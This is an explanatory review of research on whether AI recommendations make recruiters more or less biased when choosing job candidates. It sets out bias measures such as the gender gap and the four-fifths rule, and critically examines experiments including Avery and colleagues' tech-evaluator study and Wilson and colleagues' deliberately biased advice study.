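# Does AI advice make people more or less biased when they choose job candidates?

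## The task, the advice and how bias is measured

AI-assisted hiring uses software to help people find, sort and choose job candidates. Some systems accept or reject applicants on their own, while others only advise a recruiter. In an advisory system, a model (a program trained on earlier examples) marks the candidates it rates highest, and the recruiter makes the choice and can ignore the marks. The hope is that the recruiter and the model will make up for each other's weaknesses, including any tendency to favour men over women or one ethnic group over another. But the recruiter may also adopt the model's biases, or follow the model only when it suits their existing preferences.

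Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to fill a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system has shown them a list of suggested candidates before they begin their own search, as Kaya and Bogers (2026) describe in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. Recruiters can work through the list or skip it, and they typically contact about 21 people per job.

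Researchers call the list of candidates in front of the chooser a slate, and in most of the experiments the chooser must pick a fixed number of people from it. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), for example, people guessed occupations from eight short biographies, and the web page accepted an answer only if it contained exactly four picks. This matters for measuring bias because choosers cannot favour one candidate without shutting out another, as they could if they rated candidates one at a time and were free to give everyone a high mark.

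A person who chooses with a model's advice forms a team with it. To measure the effect of the advice, experimenters compare the team's choices with those of the person alone, who sees the same slate of candidates without the model's recommendations. They also look at the model alone, taking its top picks as the final choices.

### Where bias can enter

*What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) separates three possible causes of a lopsided shortlist: who is available in the profession, what the algorithm shows or recommends, and what the person prefers. In the United States, women make up 3.5% of plumbers and 94% of nannies. A recruiter without any gender preference may shortlist four male plumbers because there were no women to choose from.

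The 2019 paper therefore defines bias relative to the slate. If half the people on the slates are women, a chooser is unbiased when half of their picks are women and biased otherwise. This definition doesn't depend on what a just outcome would be. A recruiter who picks seven men for every woman from slates with that same ratio counts as unbiased, even if an unfair process produced the slates.

Experimenters can separate the three causes by design. The slates in the 2022 experiment held equal numbers of women and men, both among the qualified candidates and among the unqualified ones, so the make-up of the profession could not tilt the result. Whatever imbalance remained came from the model, the person or the two together. (Whether a balanced slate is itself a remedy for bias is a separate matter, with experiments of its own.)

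### Three measures

The true positive rate is the share of qualified candidates who get chosen:

true positive rate = qualified candidates chosen ÷ all qualified candidates

It measures how good the choices are. Computed for women and men separately, it also gives the main measure of bias, the gender gap:

gender gap = true positive rate for women − true positive rate for men

A gap above zero favours women and a gap below zero favours men.

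The selection-rate ratio leaves qualification out. It compares how often the members of two groups get chosen at all:

selection-rate ratio = (women chosen ÷ women on the slates) ÷ (men chosen ÷ men on the slates)

A ratio of 1 means parity. The formula works for any two groups, including groups defined by race or nationality. Kaya and Bogers use a version that counts only qualified candidates. It divides one group's true positive rate by the other's, whereas the gender gap subtracts them.

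When a chooser picks four of eight people at random, each candidate has a four-in-eight chance of being picked, qualified or not. If four are qualified, two of them are picked on average, giving a true positive rate of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The random model that Peng and colleagues included as a baseline in 2022 scored between 0.49 and 0.51 in every occupation. A rate of 0.6 is therefore only a little better than choosing at random. Since the number of places equals the number of qualified people, the rate is also the share of picks that were right, and every wrong pick leaves one qualified person out. A single slate is weak evidence of skill, because a random chooser finds at least three of the four qualified candidates about a quarter of the time.

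The four-fifths rule also appears in this literature. It comes from guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, issued with other agencies in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. A rate below that threshold may not count if the numbers are small, and a rate above it may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

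The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that US courts have generally declined to treat it as the test for discrimination. Kaya and Bogers, who work with Danish data, use the 80% line only for illustration. The rule's official standing is also in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional, but noted that they were still in effect. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action to rescind them in November 2026.

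Raghavan and Kim give two cases that show how crude a ratio can be. An employer who hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the four-fifths rule over a difference of half a percentage point, but one who hires 90% and 73% passes with a difference of 17 points. The ratio is cruder still when the numbers are small. A firm with ten male and ten female applicants that hires three of the men and two of the women fails the rule to the disadvantage of women. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed to the disadvantage of men. When four people are chosen from a single slate of four women and four men, the only possible results are an even split, a three-to-one split (a ratio of 0.33) or all four places going to one sex, so the 80% threshold only tests whether the split is even.

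### A worked example

Suppose a person working alone sees 100 slates of eight candidates and must pick four from each. Every slate has two qualified women, two qualified men, two unqualified women and two unqualified men, so there are 200 qualified women and 200 qualified men in total. If the person picks 130 of the qualified women and 110 of the qualified men, the true positive rate (the share of qualified candidates picked) is 240 ÷ 400 = 0.60. The rate is 0.65 for women and 0.55 for men, so the gender gap is 0.65 − 0.55 = +0.10.

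These figures don't determine the selection-rate ratio, which also depends on the other 160 picks, all of them unqualified people. If those picks are split evenly between women and men, the person has chosen 210 women and 190 men in all, and the men's selection rate is 0.90 of the women's. If 70 are women and 90 are men, the totals are 200 and 200, and the ratio is 1. If 95 are women and 65 are men, the totals are 225 and 175, and the ratio of 0.78 breaches the four-fifths rule. The true positive rate and the gender gap are the same in all three cases.

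The measures can also disagree in the other direction. A person who picks 120 qualified women and 120 qualified men has a gender gap of zero. But if the same person also picks 110 unqualified women and 50 unqualified men, they choose men at 0.74 times the rate for women. This person does favor women, but only among unqualified candidates, whom the gender gap leaves out.

Accuracy also limits how large the gap can get. At an overall true positive rate of 0.60, the rates for the two genders could be as far apart as 1.00 and 0.20. At 0.95, they can differ by at most 0.10, because there are few mistakes to distribute unevenly. A small gap in a very accurate team may be partly due to this limit.

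A gap can also arise by chance. If the choices were independent of one another, an unbiased chooser would produce a gap of 0.10 or more, in either direction, about one time in 25 with 200 qualified people of each gender. Many researchers would accept a gap of that size as a finding, but it would not meet the stricter 1% standard that Peng and colleagues applied in 2022, with twice as many slates for each occupation.

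### Four things advice can do

Suppose this person now receives a model's advice and their true positive rate rises to 0.70. The invented figures below show four possible effects on the gender gap. The last one requires a different person, who shows no bias when working alone.

| Who chooses | Qualified women chosen (of 200) | Qualified men chosen (of 200) | True positive rate | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
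| First person alone | 130 | 110 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Team: advice reduces the person's bias | 141 | 139 | 0.70 | +0.01 |
| Team: advice leaves the person's bias as it was | 150 | 130 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Team: advice passes on the bias of a model that favours men | 134 | 146 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| Second person alone | 120 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Team: advice creates a bias | 126 | 154 | 0.70 | −0.14 |

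Accuracy improves by the same amount in every team, which is why a study that reported only accuracy would miss the differences entirely.

The effects can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose the first person follows the advice on a random half of the slates and ignores it on the other half. The team's gap is then the average of the person's gap and the model's. If the model's own gap is −0.20, the team's gap is −0.05, and the team has taken on part of the model's bias. If the model's gap is −0.10, the team's gap is zero, but only because two opposite biases cancel out. They would not cancel in a job where the person and the model lean the same way. Even advice from a coin toss would halve this person's gap to +0.05, while lowering the true positive rate to 0.55. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that anybody judged more fairly, and an experiment can't show which effect occurred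 if it leaves out the model-alone condition.

People may also show selective adherence, which means following advice when it agrees with their own preferences and overriding it when it does not. If they do, even an unbiased model can leave their bias unchanged or increase it, because they follow only the advice they agree with.

### How employers choose without advice

People are biased when they choose candidates without AI advice. The best evidence comes from résumé audits, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications with matching qualifications but different signals of identity, usually the name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time. Audits have also found discrimination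 against older applicants and applicants with disabilities that is at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities.

In the largest recent American audit, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications with randomly assigned names for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 firms. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points relative to a distinctively white one, or 9% of the average rate for Black names. The selection-rate ratio was about 0.92, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, even though the random assignment leaves little doubt that the names caused the difference.

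The penalty varied widely between firms, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. For gender, Kline and colleagues found no significant average difference, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women, with a standard deviation between firms of 2.7 percentage points. Averages in the advice experiments can also hide opposing biases. In the 2022 experiment each slate went to a different participant, so the result for "the person alone" is an average over many people, and the gap can be near zero even if many of them favour one group or the other.

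Audits record whether an employer responds to an application, and an employer can respond to as many as it likes. In the slate task, a person must pick four people out of eight. Audits establish that names sway real employers, but because of this difference they do not give the size of the gap to expect in the slate task.

### Four positions

Researchers who have added a model's advice to this picture have reached conclusions that fall into four broad positions:

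- Advice reduces human bias, because it directs people to qualified candidates they would otherwise have passed over.
- People take over the model's bias, because they follow its recommendations even when those recommendations are skewed.
- People keep their own bias whatever the advice, because they accept the recommendations they like and override the rest.
- The effect depends on which model gives the advice, so that the same kind of chooser can become less biased with one model and more biased with another.

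## The case that advice reduces human bias

Recruiters often know little about the people they judge. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites research in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, and another study in which hiring managers paid less attention to résumés with Roma-sounding names. A recruiter who can't tell how good a particular woman is may fall back on beliefs about women in that line of work. People who think advice reduces bias argue that an accurate score for each candidate makes recruiters rely less on such beliefs. If they are right, advice should help most where résumés reveal least. *Better Together* (2025) suggests that résumés reveal little in early-career technical hiring, and that reports from AI interviews may be especially informative there.

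### How a score displaces a stereotype

Economists call this kind of guessing statistical discrimination. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, describe an employer who sees a test score made up of the candidate's true skill plus random error. The employer's best estimate of the skill is:

estimate = reliability × individual score + (1 − reliability) × average assumed for the candidate's group

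Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill:

reliability = variance of skill ÷ (variance of skill + variance of error)

At a reliability of 0 the score is pure noise and the employer judges entirely by group. At 1 the group drops out.

Suppose a woman and a man both score 70, and the evaluator assumes that men average 60 and women 50.

| Reliability of the score | Estimate for the man | Estimate for the woman | Woman minus man | Extra points she needs to draw level |
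|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63 | 56 | −7 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 60 | −5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 66 | −2 | 2.5 |

The last column matters most to someone choosing from a slate. If one place is left and the two candidates are equal, the man gets it even when the gap is only two points. But a woman who is clearly better will get the place if the more reliable score is used, while with the less reliable score she could be 20 points ahead and still lose it.

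Evaluators normally have their own impression of a candidate as well as the model's advice. If their impression has a reliability of 0.5, adding an equally noisy score with independent errors raises the reliability to two thirds and shrinks the gap from 5 points to 3.3. If the model makes the same errors as the evaluator, its advice changes neither the reliability nor the gap.

Aigner and Cain themselves doubted that mistaken beliefs about groups could explain much discrimination. They reasoned that an employer who underrates women will overpay men and should eventually lose to competitors who judge better. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2021) shows that researchers who ignore such beliefs will mistake their effects for a preference for one group. The difference matters here because information can correct a belief, while an evaluator who prefers to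 hire men may go on doing so whatever score a candidate gets.

### The experiment with tech evaluators

The best evidence that AI advice reduces human bias comes from Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* They advertised a real web developer job in the United States and had applicants type answers to five interview questions. A commercial AI tool scored the answers out of 100. They then recruited 507 people who worked in the American tech industry, 84% of whom had a role in hiring, and paid each $20 to evaluate applicants.

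Each evaluator saw two women and two men in random order, drawn from a pool of 300 applicants. They read each applicant's interview answers and a short profile covering education, experience and programming languages, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the applicant would perform in the job. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the ratings would affect who was hired. Evaluators could give everybody a high mark, which they could not do in the slate task.

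Avery and colleagues randomly assigned the evaluators to three arms. One group saw first names, which usually reveal gender. Another saw the same profiles without names, and the last saw the names plus the AI score. (The arm sizes they report add up to 503, four short of the total.)

| What evaluators saw | Evaluators | Average rating, men | Average rating, women | Women minus men | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
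| Name | 202 | 74.5 | 71.6 | −2.9 | .03 |
| No name | 156 | 73.7 | 73.5 | −0.2 | .92 |
| Name and AI score | 145 | 56.8 | 55.7 | −1.1 | .61 |

When evaluators could see names, they rated women 0.15 standard deviations lower than men, a small but statistically significant gap. The gap was wider at the top of the ratings, where men were 7.7 percentage points more likely to get a rating in the top tenth. It disappeared when evaluators couldn't see names, so it came from knowing the applicant's gender and not from weaker applications. Men's ratings were about the same with and without names, while women's were lower with names, though evaluators who saw no names may have assumed that every applicant was a man.

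With the AI score there was again no significant gap. Avery and colleagues conclude that the score removed the bias.

### Did the gap really close?

The gap in the arm with AI scores was not statistically significant, but its standard error of about 1.5 points gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4 points in men's favour to 2 in women's. That range includes the 2.9-point gap that evaluators showed without the score, so the experiment can't rule out that the score left the average bias unchanged.

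Testing whether the AI score reduced bias requires comparing the two gaps with each other. The average gap narrowed by 1.8 points, but the change was not statistically significant (p = .32, or .22 after adjusting for applicants' characteristics and AI scores).

The evidence is stronger at the top of the scale, which matters most because employers hire from there. At the 90th percentile of ratings, the gap differed by 6.6 points between the two arms (p = .02). The other three comparisons, at the mean, the median and the 75th percentile, gave p-values between .22 and .81. A simple correction for running four tests would raise the p-value of .02 to .08.

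With AI scores, the gap at the 90th percentile reversed, putting women an estimated 4.6 points ahead of men. A more reliable score can shrink a gap between equally good men and women towards zero, but it can't reverse the gap unless the score favours women. The tool gave women slightly higher scores on average, 32 against 30, but that difference could easily be chance.

In Avery and colleagues' study, about 40% of evaluators said that men were better at web development than women. With names visible, this group rated women 5.6 points below men. With AI scores, the gap was only 0.6 points, a statistically significant change. Evaluators who did not think men were better showed no significant gap in either arm. The formula predicts this pattern, since a score can only displace a stereotype in people who hold one, and I find it hard to dismiss.

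However, Avery and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and they asked about beliefs only after the evaluators had finished rating, so seeing the AI scores may have changed some answers. The evaluators who thought men were better also gave ratings about 6.5 points further from the AI score than the others did. If the score corrected their beliefs, we would expect them to have relied on it at least as much as the others did.

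Anchoring could produce a similar result without correcting any beliefs. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that an interface can anchor reviewers on a model's score, pulling their own judgement towards it. In Avery and colleagues' study, the AI scores averaged 31, and evaluators who saw them gave an average rating of 56 instead of 73. Evaluators would produce that drop if they put 40% of the weight on the AI score and 60% on the rating they would have given anyway. The same weights would turn the original gap of −2.9 into about −0.9, close to the observed −1.1.

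Under this explanation, random scores would also have narrowed the average gap. An extra study arm could have tested this. Evaluators didn't copy the tool, since only 8% of their ratings fell within five points of its score. They were also 6 percentage points more likely to rate a woman below her AI score than a man below his (p = .02), which suggests that some of the original bias remained.

### How biased could the tool be?

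The argument can still hold if the score is somewhat biased. In the worked example, the evaluator's gap was 7 points at a reliability of 0.3 and 2 points at 0.8. Suppose the more reliable score is a few points too low for women and the evaluator doesn't know. Each point of that bias adds 0.8 points to the gap, so the woman is still better off than before if the bias is less than 6.25 points. An evaluator who knew the size of the bias could add the points back, as Aigner and Cain note.

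Avery and colleagues made a similar calculation for the whole hiring process, including who applies. In an earlier stage of the study, they told some of the 726 people interested in the job that AI would assess their answers, and the rest that a hiring team would. With AI assessment, women's completion rate rose by 18 percentage points from 52% and men's fell by 13 points from 60%, which raised women's share of completed applications from 22% to 29% (p = .11).

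The researchers combined the two experiments and estimated that AI raised women's share of applicants at the 90th percentile of ratings from about 5% to 12.5%. They also estimated how much evaluators' ratings depended on the AI score, then cut women's AI scores by 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% and recalculated the ratings. With a 25% cut, women did worse than without AI only at the very top of the ranking. Around the middle of the ranking, there were more women than without AI even with a 100% cut.

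This margin is smaller than it sounds, because women's scores averaged only 32, so a 25% cut removes about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The calculation also assumes that evaluators would trust a biased tool as much as the original one. More importantly, it includes the extra women who completed their applications, and they account for the entire gain in the middle of the ranking. A recruiter with a fixed slate doesn't get these extra applicants, so less bias than these figures imply could cancel the benefit of the advice alone.

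Advice given as a tick beside a name can also widen the gap between an evaluator's views of men and women. Suppose an evaluator thinks that 20% of male applicants and 10% of female applicants are strong, and the model ticks every strong candidate but also 20% of the weak ones. After seeing a tick, the evaluator should think a man has a 56% chance of being strong and a woman 36%. The gap has doubled from 10 percentage points to 20, even though the model treats both groups alike. If the model ticked only 1% of weak candidates, the chances would be 96% and 92%. Avery and colleagues assume that evaluators update their beliefs in the same way, and show that a high mark removes the gap completely only when weak candidates never receive one.

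### The supplier's stake

Avery and colleagues do not name the company behind the tool. Adamovic (2021) describes it in the trial's registration, *Understanding the Implications of AI in the Job Application Process*, as a collaborating tech firm that set the scores without the researchers' influence. Sapia.ai, which sells chat-based interview software, identifies itself as the supplier in *Sapia.ai's AI greatly narrows the gender disparity in workplaces* and uses the findings to promote its product. The working paper acknowledges support from the Australian Research Council and mentions no funding from the company.

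The company's marketing overstates the experiment's results. Its chief executive, Barb Hyman, writes in *How AI recruitment reduces gender bias in traditionally male-dominated workplaces* that evaluators who saw the AI score chose equal numbers of men and women, but the evaluators only rated candidates. Hyman also presents a 36% reduction in the gender gap as the result for the whole process, but Avery and colleagues report that figure for application completion.

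Hyman says that women consistently score higher than men on Sapia.ai's assessments. If so, part of any narrowing of the gender gap may come from a tool that favours women. The experiment had no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so it can't show whether women's higher scores were deserved. An employer can't assume that another model would be neutral. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), 20 language models on average favoured women and Black candidates and disfavoured disabled candidates.

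### Evidence from other employers

A second randomised experiment in which an AI score narrowed a gap would strengthen the case considerably, but the closest recent studies did not test this effect. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) found more women on AI shortlists than on human ones, but the recruiters and the AI scored candidates separately. Kaya and Bogers compared recruiters' choices at Jobindex with and without recommendations, but the recruiters chose when to use them. The portal also hid candidates' names, photos and gender, so the study is a poor test of whether recruiters rely on a score instead of a stereotype triggered by a name.

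*Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) studied an American retailer whose 1,363 stores introduced a computer-scored personality test between June 1999 and June 2000. Managers saw each applicant's percentile and a red, yellow or green code. They still decided whom to hire, although the firm strongly discouraged them from hiring anyone coded red. Because the stores adopted the test at different times, the researchers could compare stores that had it with stores that didn't yet.

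The racial mix of new hires did not measurably change, even though Black and Hispanic applicants did worse on the test than white applicants. Typical job tenure rose by about 10% for both minority and white workers. Autor and Scarborough explain that a test's effect on minority hiring depends mainly on how biased it is relative to the informal judgement it supplements. They conclude that neither was biased in these stores, which would mean the managers had no bias for the test to reduce. The data came from the test's supplier, whose agreement with the researchers required only that their conclusions be factually accurate.

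## The case that people take over the model's bias

Autor and Scarborough's explanation also implies that advice more biased than the recruiter should make choices less fair. Researchers who think people take over a model's bias argue that this happens easily, because recruiters seldom have the time or evidence to notice that a recommendation is biased. Researchers can test the idea only if they control the bias in the advice, which Avery and colleagues did not.

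### An experiment with deliberately biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, wrote the AI advice themselves. They recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, an online panel, and had usable data from 528. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. The four qualified candidates were two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was a man of another race whose work history was in a different occupation.

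Eight of the 16 occupations were high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, that paid about $110,000 to $135,000 a year. The other eight were low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, that paid $30,000 to $35,000. Wilson and colleagues included both kinds because Americans tend to associate white people with high-status work, so the AI's advice could either match that stereotype or go against it.

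ChatGPT-4o wrote the work histories. Forty other people rated how qualified each candidate was, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings for each job. They then added names and memberships, such as an office in a Black student union, to signal race.

Participants saw a green tick beside each candidate the supposed AI recommended and a red cross beside the others. The unqualified candidate never got a tick. The advice came in three strengths:

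- Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate.
- Moderately biased advice favoured one group about three quarters of the time. The researchers took the rates from three real language models, using the method of an earlier audit, and also reversed them to favour the other group.
- Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Everyone made a first set of picks without advice, then one set with each strength of advice in random order. That gave 2,300 sets of picks. The researchers dropped 345 because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate. They dropped another 429 because the neutral and moderate advice given to the first wave of participants had recommended candidates at the wrong rates. That left 1,526 sets.

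Every remaining set contains three of the four qualified candidates, so two must be from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues therefore measured how likely a participant was to pick a white majority.

### How closely people followed the advice

The paper labels biased advice "congruent" or "incongruent" with stereotypes, but for low-status jobs the congruent advice favours white candidates when the bias is moderate and non-white candidates when it is severe. The table below is therefore organised by which candidates the advice favoured.

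| Advice | High-status jobs: advice favours white candidates | High-status jobs: people pick a white majority | Low-status jobs: advice favours white candidates | Low-status jobs: people pick a white majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.493 | – | 0.414 |
| Neutral | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.500 | 0.537 |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 0.737 | 0.750 | 0.765 | 0.704 |
| Moderate, for non-white candidates | 0.263 | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.227 |
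| Severe, for white candidates | 1.000 | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.848 |
| Severe, for non-white candidates | 0.000 | 0.093 | 0.000 | 0.138 |

For high-status jobs, people without advice picked a white majority about half the time, and neutral advice barely changed that rate. Moderately biased advice moved it to 75.0% or 25.0%, depending on the direction of the bias, and severely biased advice moved it to 90.4% or 9.3%. The pattern for low-status jobs was similar but a little weaker.

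Under moderate bias, people's choices came within 1.3 points of the advice for high-status jobs and within 6.1 points for low-status jobs. None of these differences was statistically significant. Under severe bias, people stopped between 9 and 15 points short of the advice. (These differences come from the rates in the table. The paper prints one of them with a misplaced decimal point and another with the wrong sign.)

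The close match under moderate bias is uncertain. The error in the first wave removed many of these trials, and if the exclusions fell evenly, each of the four moderate figures is based on about 70 sets of picks. The margin of error is then around 10 points, so a match to within a point or two is partly luck. Some of the shifts were also not statistically significant. In low-status jobs, for example, moderate advice for non-white candidates lowered the rate from 0.414 to 0.227 (p = .22).

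### What "up to 90%" means

Wilson and colleagues write in their abstract that people favoured the same candidates as the AI up to 90% of the time, but this figure applies only to severely biased AI and high-status jobs. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) wrongly reports it as a result for moderately biased AI. The figure for moderately biased AI, whose level of bias was closer to what the researchers measured in real models, is 75%.

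The advice, shown as a row of ticks and crosses, had a large influence, but it decided fewer than 90% of the choices, since about half would have gone the same way without it. If people followed severely biased advice on some slates and chose as they would have alone on the rest, they would have to follow it on about 81% of slates to reach the rates of 0.904 or 0.093 in high-status jobs. In low-status jobs, they would have to follow it on 74% of slates when it favours white candidates and 67% when it favours non-white candidates.

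With three interview places for four qualified candidates, the average chance of an interview is 75%. When participants pick a white majority 90.4% of the time, a white candidate's chance is 95% and a non-white candidate's is 55%, a selection-rate ratio of 0.58. When the advice moderately favors white candidates, the chances are about 88% and 63%, a ratio of 0.71. Both ratios would breach the four-fifths rule.

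Because the number of picks was odd, even participants with no preference had to favour one group, and a small influence could decide which one. But the design also limited how unequal the outcome could be. At least one person from each group got a place, so the ratio couldn't fall below 0.5. With only two places to fill, someone who followed severely biased advice would have picked no one from one group.

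### Was the advice only breaking ties?

The four main candidates were about equally good, and participants had to leave one out. Someone who can't tell four résumés apart has no reason to ignore a red cross and loses nothing by following it. In Aigner and Cain's terms, if your own impression doesn't separate the candidates, any score you believe has some reliability will determine your choice. Participants had reason to believe the AI was somewhat reliable, because the instructions described it as a new tool developed to help with hiring decisions.

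They also had little reason to search for differences because, unlike in Avery and colleagues' experiment, no real job depended on their picks. In 15% of the original trials, participants chose the one plainly unqualified candidate, which suggests that some weren't reading closely.

The experiment therefore can't show whether people would pass over a strong Black candidate for a weaker white one because a model recommended it. It can't show any effect on accuracy either. The remaining three candidates were qualified no matter whom the participant left out, so the true positive rate was 0.75 in every trial the researchers kept.

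Still, a bias that only breaks ties can do real harm, because a recruiter with a good short list will often struggle to choose between the people on it. If the tool favours white candidates whenever the choice is close, non-white candidates will lose most of those decisions.

People also follow biased advice when they can see the right answer for themselves. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which participants acted as clinicians and sorted pictures of tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. People can do this well without help. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on one kind of sample, and participants followed it, making mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. They kept making the same mistakes after the advice stopped.

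In three new experiments, Vicente and Matute found that warnings helped only partly. Participants whose instructions stressed the AI's 20% error rate followed its mistakes less than those who read that it was 80% correct. A general warning about errors and bias also made people adopt the AI's bias less, but those with AI support still made more errors than those without it. The samples had no race or gender, so "bias" here means only a consistent error. Even so, the results make it hard to attribute all of Wilson and colleagues' findings to tie-breaking.

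### The order of the trials

Wilson and colleagues always had people choose without advice first, to avoid influencing those choices. Practice, tiredness or boredom could therefore explain part of the change between the first trial and the later ones.

This weakness doesn't affect the main finding, because the trials with advice came in random order and the researchers assigned the direction of the bias at random. In high-status jobs, the rate was 0.904 when the advice was severely biased toward white candidates and 0.093 when it was severely biased toward non-white candidates. That difference of 81 percentage points doesn't depend on the first trial. In low-status jobs, the difference was 71 points. Only the content of the advice can plausibly explain gaps this large.

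### People who showed no bias alone

A more serious limit is that the participants had no significant bias for the advice to correct. Skewed advice can only make people who already treat both groups alike more biased or leave them unchanged, so this experiment could show advice creating a bias but not reducing one.

Wilson and colleagues see the balanced choices as a hopeful sign that racial bias may have declined. Alternatively, the résumés may have made race too obvious. A student association with "Black" or "Hispanic" in its name may make people take care to look fair in a way that a candidate's name alone does not.

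Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues raised this concern about their own experiment, which had a similar result, in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022). They asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and to send either medical help or the police. The summaries stated the man's race, and some said he was Muslim. Participants without advice showed no significant bias, but Adam and colleagues cautioned that a subtler cue, such as a name or an accent, might have revealed some.

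When a biased model recommended calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, participants did so too. Among clinicians, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and the ratio was almost the same for the other participants. The participants without advice were a separate group in this study, so the order of the trials can't explain the result.

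Wording made a large difference, however. When the same biased model flagged a call for risk of violence without telling people what to do, their decisions stayed unbiased. The ticks and crosses in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were more like instructions than flags, and a recruitment tool that reported facts about candidates might have less influence.

### People who thought little of the advice

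After participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment made their picks, only 8% rated the quality of the advice as poor, and 15% said it had not been important to their decisions. People who found the advice good or important tended to make more biased choices, but it influenced the others too.

For high-status jobs, participants who called the advice poor were 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates when severely biased advice favoured non-white candidates than when they had no advice. Among those who considered the advice unimportant, severely biased advice changed choices by only 4 points on average when it agreed with the stereotype, but by 49.3 points when it went against it.

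Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar stereotype more easily and so resist it better. They cite an experiment with German and Turkish candidates, in which Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found that people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. This would mean that critical users are protected only against the kinds of bias they expect.

The numbers are too small to rely on. Eight per cent of 528 people is about 42. If they were spread evenly over the conditions, only about ten of them saw severe advice for non-white candidates in high-status jobs, and each contributed a single set of picks. Participants also rated the advice after choosing, and they rated all of it together, including the neutral advice. Someone who called it poor may not have thought so while picking. Wilson and colleagues present this part of the analysis as exploratory.

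### Taking an association test first

Some employers use implicit association tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants sort words such as "capable" and "incapable", along with faces or names, as fast as they can, and their speed serves as a measure of how strongly they link a racial group with high or low status. Wilson and colleagues gave the test to some participants before the hiring task and to the rest afterwards.

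People who picked candidates first favoured white candidates more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Among those who took the test first, this gap was smaller or reversed. Their preference in high-status jobs was 13.0 points higher for Black candidates and 12.7 points higher for Hispanic candidates. For Asian candidates, the difference between the two groups came mainly from low-status jobs, where those who took the test first had a 12.6-point lower preference for them.

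The overall interaction between task order and job status was significant (p = .006), but no pairwise comparison was. The University of Washington, where three of the four researchers work, went further in its announcement, saying that bias dropped 13%.

The test also showed little sign of helping people resist biased advice, which is what an employer would want it to do. The figures combine choices made with and without advice, and Wilson and colleagues found that the test's effect on stereotyped choices didn't vary significantly with the advice (p = .62). People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices either. The test may have prompted people to think about race and status before they began, in which case a simple reminder might work as well.

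### Can a human reviewer catch the bias?

Wilson and colleagues conclude that systems in which a person reviews the AI's advice "cannot effectively mitigate AI biases as they are currently implemented", because the bias passes to the reviewer. Employers and regulators often treat this review as a safeguard, and in a 2024 survey the paper cites, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without it. Wilson and colleagues call for independent audits of the models and better training for the people who use them. They don't propose removing people, whom they value for their flexibility, accountability and moral judgement.

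Kyra Wilson put the finding more bluntly in the University of Washington's announcement: "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The experiment supports this for a reviewer who sees one slate and can't tell the candidates apart, but such a reviewer could hardly do better. If a model recommends two white candidates, it may be biased or they may be good applicants, and a reviewer can only tell which over many slates. Each participant saw one slate with moderate bias and one with severe bias. A recruiter who used the same tool for months would have a better chance of noticing a pattern, particularly if the tool kept rejecting people who were clearly better.

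People who are more hopeful about AI advice can cite the same results. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, report that in high-status jobs people picked a white majority 90.4% of the time when the AI favoured white candidates, and a non-white majority 90.7% of the time when it favoured non-white candidates. They don't mention that both figures come from the severe condition. Advice against the stereotype moved people about as far as advice that agreed with it, with shifts of 41 points in one direction and 40 in the other compared with no advice.

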